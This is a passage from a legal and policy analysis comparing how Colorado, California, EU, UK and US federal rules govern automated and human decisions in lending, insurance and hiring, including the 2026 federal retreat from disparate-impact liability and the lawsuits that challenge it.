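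Business groups opposed the presumption. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft confused correlation with causation. It covered scores that a decision-maker had seen and that were "consistent with the outcome". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool would therefore trigger the presumption. This is a fair point about individual cases, since agreeing with a score is weak evidence that the score influenced the decision. But only the employer can find out whether its staff would have decided differently without the score. The presumption also determines only whether the applicant gets a disclosure and a review, not whether anyone discriminated.

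Crenshaw also asked the state to exclude simple "if-then" rules, such as an automatic refusal below a fixed income, on the grounds that such tools have no discretion. That would have removed many points tables from the law. The August draft had treated a very simple rule as covered, in its example of a charity's system that refused a grant because the applicant's income was above $75,000. Covering such rules makes sense if the aim is to let people correct a wrong income figure, since wrong data can lead to a wrong decision under a simple rule as well as a complex one. Unlike the Chamber, three consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

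The Act still distinguishes tools by type. Its definition of automated decision-making technology excludes calculators, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. A lender could therefore avoid the Act by having an employee read a score off a spreadsheet and decide what to do with it. The applicant would have no right to an explanation under the Act, even if the employee nearly always followed the score.

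California's ADMT rules, which also apply from January 2027, give stronger rights than Colorado's but to fewer people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decisions. They don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Their list of covered decisions also leaves out insurance. Covered businesses generally have to offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or a human appeal, which is more than Colorado requires.

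Both states rely heavily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. Colorado tries to avoid these problems by requiring reviewers to be trained, to look at the primary evidence and not to defer to the system by default. According to Staney, the adopted rules also bar AI from assisting in the review.

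The review may come too late to help much. A Colorado employer has 30 days to send its disclosure and another 45 days to complete a review if the candidate asks for one. A candidate who asks on the day the disclosure arrives could therefore wait 75 days after the original decision. By then the employer has probably filled the job, and in other cases a loan or tenancy may no longer be available.

### Most Colorado insurers are exempt

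The 2026 law's list of important decisions includes insurance underwriting, pricing and claims, but another section exempts most of them. Insurers that are subject to the state's 2021 insurance statute on outside data and models count as complying with the new Act "in the practice of insurance". As worded, the section only requires an insurer to be *subject* to the 2021 statute, so an insurer that broke that statute would answer to the insurance commissioner but would still count as complying with the Act.

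If a Colorado motor insurer's model rejects the delivery driver, she will therefore probably have no right under the Act to a disclosure within 30 days or to human review. She also gets no explanation from the governance documents that the insurer keeps under the 2021 statute. If the same company's software rejected her for a job, she would have all the Act's rights, because the exemption does not cover insurers as employers.

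Legislators included the exemption because the insurance commissioner already supervises these companies and two sets of rules could conflict. They also authorized the commissioner to make rules on the notices insurers send to customers. If the commissioner does so, insurance customers could have rights similar to other people's. The August draft from the attorney general's office included an example in which a home insurer had to explain an automated refusal to pay a claim. The example assumed the insurer was subject to the Act, but few home insurers will be.

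Even without the exemption, the Act would cover only some insurance prices. A higher price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is both materially worse than similar customers get and likely to seriously limit access to the service. The nurse's 10 per cent surcharge for requesting a quote after midnight would probably not meet both conditions.

### High-risk AI and consumer credit in the European Union

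The EU's AI Act also treats kinds of insurance differently. Its list of high-risk uses covers life and health insurance, along with evaluating people's creditworthiness, but not motor or home insurance. The Act's preamble mentions the risk that badly designed systems in life and health insurance could exclude people financially or discriminate against them. The same concern could arguably apply to motor insurance, since some drivers cannot legally work without it.

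The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, examine its training data for possible bias, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The insurer or lender that uses the system has to assess its effect on fundamental rights, tell people it is being used, and keep the logs. The Act lets developers exempt some systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile individuals, as insurance pricing nearly always does.

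One provision lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, if other data will not do and strict safeguards are in place. For those systems, it fills a gap in general discrimination law, which does not specify how insurers may lawfully test for discrimination. An insurer would still have to get the data from customers, who may not want to give it.

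The AI Act also creates a right to an explanation. If a firm bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a life insurer could not avoid it by having an underwriter approve each of the model's recommendations. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it will matter most when a person had a real part in the decision.

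No one has benefited from these provisions yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The right to an explanation depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

The definition of AI will matter once the rules apply. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that some uses of linear and logistic regression fall outside it because they amount to basic data processing. The guidelines are not binding, but insurers' generalised linear models are closely related to these methods. A life insurer that priced with such a model might therefore argue that it owed customers no explanation, while a rival that reached almost the same prices with gradient-boosted trees clearly would owe one. Customers harmed by the simpler model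 need protection at least as much as those harmed by the more complex one.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem because its trigger does not mention AI. It has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, though not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing of personal data, she can ask for human intervention, which entitles her to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her own view and have the lender review its decision. A points total in a spreadsheet is probably enough to trigger these rights, so a lender gains little by switching to a simpler model.

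The Directive also contains duties that apply whether a person or a model makes the decision. A lender must promptly tell a borrower that it has refused her, and it may not discriminate against her on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter. It may not base its assessment on sensitive data, such as health data, or use information from social networks. Insurers offering a policy linked to a loan may not use a past cancer diagnosis once a set period, of at most 15 years, has passed since treatment ended.

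### One refusal under each law

Three firms that refuse the same applicant can have different duties, depending on what triggers each law. At the first firm, an employee decides on her own judgment. At the second, a spreadsheet totals points chosen by experienced staff, and an employee reads the total but has real authority to depart from it. At the third, a machine-learning model refuses the applicant and nobody checks the decision. The table shows the main duties each law would impose. Where an entry is "none", other laws may still apply.

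| Law and type of refusal | Employee | Spreadsheet and employee | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Equal Credit Opportunity Act**: loan | No discrimination; specific reasons | Same | Same |
| **US state insurance law**: motor cover | No unfair discrimination | Same | Same, plus a governance programme in many states |
| **Colorado's 2026 law**: loan, job or home | None | None | Notice; disclosure within 30 days; correction; human review |
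| **Colorado's 2026 law**: motor cover | None | None | None for most insurers |
| **California's ADMT rules**: job or home | None | None | Notice; information; usually an opt-out or human appeal |
| **New York City's Local Law 144**: job | None | Probably none | Bias audit; notice |
| **GDPR rules on automated decisions**: any significant refusal | None | None | Explanation of the logic; usually human review |
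| **EU Consumer Credit Directive**: loan | No discrimination; prompt notice of refusal | Same, and probably explanation and human review | Same, with explanation and human review |
| **EU AI Act, from December 2027**: loan, life or health cover | None | None | Risk controls; notice; explanation |
| **EU AI Act**: motor cover | None | None | No high-risk duties |

A weakness of laws written for technology is that most of them don't cover spreadsheets, even though a spreadsheet can apply the same unfair rule to thousands of people and its user may follow the result almost every time. Of these laws, only the Consumer Credit Directive treats a spreadsheet much like a model.

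Laws written for automation also add protections that the neutral American duties lack. They usually offer reconsideration, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused borrower reasons but no right to have the decision reconsidered. Reconsideration could help people refused by a tired or prejudiced loan officer just as well, though lawmakers have treated it as protection against machines. A neutral law could require a different employee to reconsider any refusal, whether a person or software made it. Firms would object to the cost, which would grow with the number of refusals, and some people would still get the same answer.

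The bias audits and risk controls are harder to apply in the same way to people and models, because an insurer can test a model before using it but can review a new underwriter's decisions only after she has made some. The two therefore need different checks, even if the same duty applies to both.

### Neutral duties with AI-specific supervision

Insurance regulators have mostly kept the same duty for human and AI decisions but supervise them differently. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards. It creates no new kind of unlawful discrimination, so an outcome that would be lawful from an underwriter is also lawful from a model. The bulletin expects insurers to have a written programme that covers AI systems from design to retirement and includes ways of testing them for errors,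 bias and unfair discrimination.

The controls are supposed to match the risk. A regulator would expect more of an insurer whose model refuses applicants without review than of one that uses AI to sort its mail. The insurer should consider how badly the system could harm customers, how involved people are in its decisions, how well the insurer can explain the results, and how much it depends on outside vendors. Connecticut's version also requires insurers based in the state to certify each year that they comply, which helps enforcement because a false certificate is easier to punish than a vague governance plan.

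The bulletin is guidance and gives customers no rights. It sets no threshold for when a disparity is too large, and regulators will usually see an insurer's programme only if they ask. To help regulators request this information, the NAIC developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires that twelve states piloted during 2026. The questionnaires cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs the systems, how its riskiest ones work and what data they use. Examiners could use the answers to decide which models to examine closely. The pilot can show whether insurers are able to answer the questions and whether the answers are useful, but it was not designed to measure whether customers fare better.

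European regulators have used a similar approach to fill the AI Act's gap on motor and home insurance. In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, which covers insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion explains how existing insurance law, including the duty to act honestly, fairly and in customers' best interests, applies to these systems, and it creates no new obligations.

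Under the opinion, national supervisors should expect a motor insurer to keep records of its data and models, try to remove bias, provide meaningful explanations and ensure human oversight, in proportion to the risk. The delivery driver would get no new right against the insurer, but if she complained, the supervisor could ask for the records. EIOPA said that after two years it would look at what supervisors had done. Until then, nobody can know whether national supervisors will read the opinion the same way.

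The United Kingdom has gone furthest in relying on existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI, because the Consumer Duty and the rules that make senior managers personally accountable already cover firms' use of it. The regulator offers firms help testing AI systems instead. UK data protection law still gives people some rights that apply only to automated decisions, such as the right to have a person reconsider a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement.

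Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers need to understand about the systems they answer for. It did not ask for an AI law. Koops's warning about abstract rules applies here. A manager who must ensure "good outcomes" knows that a discriminatory model would be a problem, but not how many tests to run before signing it off.

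## What happens when the general duty is narrowed or overridden?

The British approach protects customers from AI only as well as the existing rules protect them from people. If a government weakens those rules, customers lose protection from both employees and models. The US federal government has been weakening its own rules since April 2025 by removing disparate impact from them.

Suppose a lender's model refuses 30 per cent of car-loan applicants from group A and 45 per cent from group B. A second model would predict defaults equally well but refuse 30 per cent of A and 38 per cent of B. If 10,000 people from group B apply, the first model refuses 700 more of them than the second would. Those 700 people would be no better off if loan officers following a printed manual had refused them. Until July 2026, the lender could be liable under the official commentary on Regulation B without intending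 harm, because it could have met its business needs with a smaller disparity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since deleted that passage.

### From an executive order to the credit rules

In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever they could. According to *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026), he also told them to reconsider pending cases and court-approved settlements that relied on it, and to explore whether federal law overrides state protections. An executive order cannot change a statute, so the order's effect in each field has depended on where the ban on disparate impact came from.

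The ban on disparate impact was easiest to remove under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers bodies that receive federal money, because there it came from agencies' regulations. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private claimants could not enforce those regulations. The Justice Department rescinded its ban in December 2025, and the health department rescinded its own in July 2026. If a hospital's software unintentionally disadvantages Black patients, neither the patients nor the health department can now use the Title VI rules on disparate impact against the hospital.

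Employment law is harder to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, nevertheless concluded on 9 June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. It objected that the guidelines push employers into decisions based on race, and it would treat a disparity only as evidence of probable intent. Under that approach, many claims about hiring software would fail for lack of intent. But *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the opinion binds only the Commission. Job applicants can still sue, so Mobley's case against Workday continues.

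In credit, the CFPB had more room to narrow the duty because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. The "effects test" for disparate impact appeared in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that was substantively the same as the proposal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law-firm summary, calls this the most significant change in the regulation's history. The FTC, which also enforces the Act, has announced that it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context.

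### Proxies that nobody intended

The new commentary keeps one part of the old protection. A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. This exception is more effective against people than against models.

Suppose nine in ten women and one in ten men hold a clothes shop's loyalty card. A lender is liable if a manager requires the card for a loan in order to keep men out, but is probably not liable if a model selects the card from thousands of variables and nobody notices.

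The case is harder if an analyst warns that the card is a proxy for sex and managers keep it because it predicts defaults. Judge Lin held in Mobley's case that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, but a court might infer intent if the card had no value except as that proxy. A lender that never tests its model avoids this question, which gives lenders a reason not to test.

The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The old commentary covered "acts or practices", while the new rule covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants. A lender's decision about where to advertise no longer counts as discouragement by itself. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) objects that online advertising lets lenders choose precisely who sees an offer. If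 software shows an ad for a cheap loan mainly to white users, the Black users who don't see it have received no words or images they could complain about.

### What "discriminate" means in the credit statute

The legal dispute is about a few words of statutory text. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the statute's purpose.

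| Statute | Key words | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes: Supreme Court in 1971, Congress in 1991 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | The same phrase | Yes for employees (2005); courts disagree about applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | "otherwise make unavailable or deny" | Yes (2015) |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "discriminate against any applicant" | The Supreme Court has not decided |

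The CFPB argues that the credit statute has no phrases like those in the other three statutes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), three days after the department's employment opinion. On this view, a lender discriminates "on the basis of" race only if race was a reason for its decision.

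Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact, and that Congress copied the phrase three years later. The CFPB answers that the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably. This seems right, so the choice of phrase is weak evidence for either side.

The opponents' better argument comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on housing finance bans discrimination "because of" race and other traits, with no phrase about results, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the section covers disparate impact. The government replies that the Court must have read it together with a neighbouring section that does contain such a phrase, and the credit statute has no such section. The Court gave almost no explanation of how it read the finance section, so the government's reply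 is plausible but partly guesswork.

The two sides also disagree about the statute's history. A 1976 Senate report invited courts and agencies to consider the effects of lenders' practices and to use *Griggs* as a guide. The Office of Legal Counsel dismisses the report because the ban on discrimination dates from 1974, and says the 1976 amendments only added protected groups. But according to the CFPB's own account, Congress reenacted the whole Act in 1976. If so, the report accompanied the text now in force, which helps the opponents, although today's Supreme Court gives such reports little weight.

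Opponents also point out that when a court sets punitive damages under the Act, it considers whether the violation was intentional. They infer that Congress expected some discrimination to be unintentional. But a lender can also violate the Act by accidentally failing to send a notice, so the provision would make sense even if the Act prohibited only deliberate discrimination.

The government has changed its reading of the statute. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Office of Legal Counsel informally advised the CFPB that the statute could reasonably cover disparate impact. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), so the office now asks which reading is best. Judges also need not defer to the CFPB's new reading.

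### Two lawsuits over the rule

Four organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Two are non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. The other two, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination and stand to lose business if lenders test less. The plaintiffs argue that disparate impact matters more now that automated models decide who gets credit and at what price.

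The plaintiffs also challenge how the CFPB made the rule. They object to the 32-day comment period, which included Thanksgiving, and say the agency's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) notes that winning on procedure would only send the rule back to the CFPB, without settling what the statute means. It predicts that the lower courts will side with the plaintiffs on the statute's meaning, but that the plaintiffs would struggle in the Supreme Court.

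The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will not finish their written arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The delay could harm borrowers because the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. The 700 car-loan applicants might therefore have no remedy even if the plaintiffs win.

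The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center represents them, so its criticism of the rule comes from a participant in the dispute. Because the two cases are in different parts of the country, two appeal courts could reach different answers, which would make a Supreme Court ruling more likely.

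### Home insurance and the housing department

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. HUD had refused to exempt home insurers' risk-based decisions from the rule, which insurers had fought in court for a decade.

If the regulation were repealed, homeowners could still bring disparate-impact claims against insurers where the Fair Housing Act applies, because the Supreme Court based *Inclusive Communities* on the statute. But they would lose HUD's support for applying the doctrine to insurance. Judges would have to decide for themselves how far an insurer must justify accurate pricing, a question Judge Pallmeyer called longstanding and difficult.

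The surviving claim in *Huskey v. State Farm* could become more vulnerable. It depends on a ban on discrimination in the terms and services connected with housing, and that ban contains no phrase about results. State Farm could argue, as the government does about the credit statute, that this part of the Act covers only intentional discrimination. The homeowners would reply that the ban, like the housing finance section, sits next to a provision that does contain such a phrase. That reply is good even on the government's reading of *Inclusive Communities*.

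Motor insurers have less to gain from the federal retreat because no general federal statute ever made them liable for disparate impact. The delivery driver in the earlier examples has always depended on state law.

### Why models make disparate impact more important

Banks and colleagues, who are legal scholars, think the federal government is discarding the doctrine just as AI makes it more necessary. Without it, US courts look for intent to discriminate or an explicit racial classification, and a model that picks up proxies for race on its own may involve neither.

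Staff can also produce disparities without prejudice, by applying a manual that happens to exclude one group. But staff who do discriminate may reveal their intent in what they say, and an investigator can question them. Narrowing the law to intentional discrimination therefore weakens protection against decisions by models more than protection against decisions by people, although the new rule is worded the same way for both.

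Banks and colleagues recognise that restoring disparate impact would not solve every problem. In the 1970s, employers often excluded Black workers with tests and diploma requirements that had little to do with the job, so removing such a barrier could make hiring fairer and more accurate. A lender's model may instead detect real differences in risk that reflect past inequality. The racial gaps in its decisions may grow even as its accuracy strengthens the lender's defence. Reducing one gap, such as the difference in refusal rates, may also widen another, such as the difference in wrongful refusals. The doctrine gives judges little guidance on which gap matters more.

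Banks and colleagues see a longer-term threat in the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution requires governments to be "colorblind". In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled that New Haven had engaged in unlawful disparate treatment by discarding the results of a fire service promotion exam because white candidates did better than Black ones. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court narrowed the part of the Voting Rights Act that lets claimants challenge electoral maps because of their racial effects. That decision does not directly change employment or housing law. But the Court narrowed the Act even though Congress had expressly told courts to consider racial effects in voting cases, so statutes with vaguer wording may be more vulnerable.

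If the Court extends this reasoning, it could restrict voluntary testing as well as lawsuits. An employer that retrains a screening model to narrow a racial gap has changed its practice because of race, and a rejected white applicant could cite *Ricci*. It is uncertain whether the applicant would win. Banks and colleagues cite Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expect courts to treat most such corrections as affirmative action, and Pauline Kim, who argues that the corrections need not classify anyone by race. The facts may also differ from those in *Ricci*, because an employer can compare models before anyone applies, whereas New Haven threw out an exam that candidates had spent months preparing for.

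### What protection is left

How much someone has lost depends on the decision. The table covers federal disparate-impact law only:

| Decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Car loan or credit card | Regulation B rejects it; a claimant must persuade a court that the CFPB misread the Act |
| Mortgage | The Fair Housing Act still covers it |
| Home insurance | The Fair Housing Act covers it in some cases; its use against risk-based decisions is disputed |
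| Job | Title VII still covers it, but mainly through private lawsuits |
| Motor insurance | No general federal duty, before or after the retreat |

Disparate treatment remains unlawful in credit, and the duty to give accurate reasons is unchanged, but those reasons are now less useful for challenging discrimination. An applicant who learned that "retail data" counted against her could once have used that to begin building a disparate-impact claim under Regulation B. Now she needs evidence that someone chose the data to exclude people like her.

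State law fills part of the gap. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of these cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Borrowers assessed by the same national lender with the same model may therefore have different protections depending on where they live.

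An anonymous commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would keep testing for disparities because they still face housing claims and state law. Lenders' groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race for these tests. Economists could check whether the rule made a difference by comparing racial gaps in car loans, which it fully affected, with gaps in mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act still covers. The main obstacle is that lenders have to record mortgage applicants' race but generally may not ask car buyers for theirs, so researchers would have to infer car buyers' race from names and addresses.

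### New Jersey's rule and race-conscious choices

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025 its civil rights agency adopted a rule on proving disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers areas such as lending, housing and employment, and it applies to decisions by staff and by software.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB gave a similar reason for its own rule, fearing that lenders would try to avoid liability by considering race when they designed their policies. Opponents complained that the CFPB had offered no example of a lender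 doing this.

Whether the argument works depends on how a lender responds to a disparity. If the car lender lowered its pass mark only for group B, it would be treating applicants differently by race, which federal law bans. Reading New Jersey's rule to require that would create the conflict the bankers describe. But the lender would have a good business reason to drop a factor that did not predict defaults, whatever the effect on either group.

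Replacing the first model with the second is the difficult case. Every applicant would face the same test, and no applicant's race would affect her result, but the lender would have chosen the test because of its racial effects. The refusal rate for group A would stay at 30 per cent, but the second model would probably refuse some members whom the first would have approved. Any of them could bring a claim like the firefighters' in *Ricci*.

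Lenders have some reason to worry about being accused of discrimination from both sides. HUD has been investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of colour. In November 2026 California joined other states in opposing that investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026). The CFPB's rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. But choosing the fairer of two models that apply to everyone takes race or sex into account much less directly than reserving a programme for particular groups, so a ruling against such programmes would not necessarily make that choice unlawful.

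### Would neutral laws survive federal preemption?

Congress can also override state laws, a power called preemption. Lawmakers removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in mid-2025, but proposals have continued, including a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Congress had not enacted a general ban on state AI laws when Colorado adopted its detailed rules on automated decisions in November.

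Such proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws. This seems to favour states whose laws regulate decisions without mentioning the technology. However, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) explains that experts disagree on what the phrase means. It clearly does not cover a law that imposes duties only on AI companies, such as California's SB 53.

It can be unclear whether a law that doesn't mention AI is general or targets AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans the unauthorised copying of a musician's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made copying easier. A court could call the law general based only on its wording, or decide from its purpose that it targets AI. Bullock also raises the case of an older law that burdens AI more than other technologies. He found no court decisions that settle these questions.

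Applying his questions to laws discussed earlier gives different degrees of risk:

| State law | Reason to call it general | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair trade practices acts | They cover every method and mostly predate modern AI | Very little |
| New Jersey's disparate-impact rule | It covers staff and software alike | It may burden firms with complex models more |
| Colorado's 2021 insurance statute | It covers outside data as well as models | It targets "algorithms and predictive models" |
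| Colorado's 2026 law | It covers some automated tools that are not AI | It replaced an AI law and never applies to an employee deciding alone |

If a heavier burden on AI were enough to make a law "specific", even a duty to give reasons could be at risk, because accurate reasons are harder to find for a complex model's decisions. That would be strange, since the duty applies equally to a loan officer. A clearer exception would protect any law that imposes the same duty whatever tool the firm uses.

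The McCarran-Ferguson Act may give state insurance law extra protection, because it shields that law from federal statutes that do not specifically relate to insurance. A preemption law that referred only to AI might therefore not override Colorado's 2021 statute or New York's insurance circular, even if a court thought they targeted AI. Congress could avoid this result by mentioning insurance in the preemption law or by setting McCarran-Ferguson aside.

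### xAI's challenge to Colorado

The federal government has also challenged state AI laws in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force for that purpose. He singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act, claiming that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado before the Act could take effect. One of its main arguments was that the Act violated free speech by making developers change what their models say to suit the state's views on discrimination. That argument fits a chatbot that answers questions about politics better than a model that gives a borrower a score of 62. The Act's duties on discrimination concerned lending and similar decisions, which anti-discrimination law has long restricted.

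The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, citing the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that firms could avoid liability for unequal effects only by considering race and sex. It also objected that the Act exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In its view, the state was therefore permitting discrimination against some groups and not others.

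Colorado's replacement law weakens the case against the state because it drops the duty of care and that exemption. Its notice requirements are also easier to defend, since US courts usually give states more freedom to require factual statements from businesses.

A state could avoid the objection to the exemption by leaving such a clause out of its law, but removing the word "AI" would not answer the objection to liability for unequal effects. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes much the same complaint about New Jersey's rule, which covers loan officers too.
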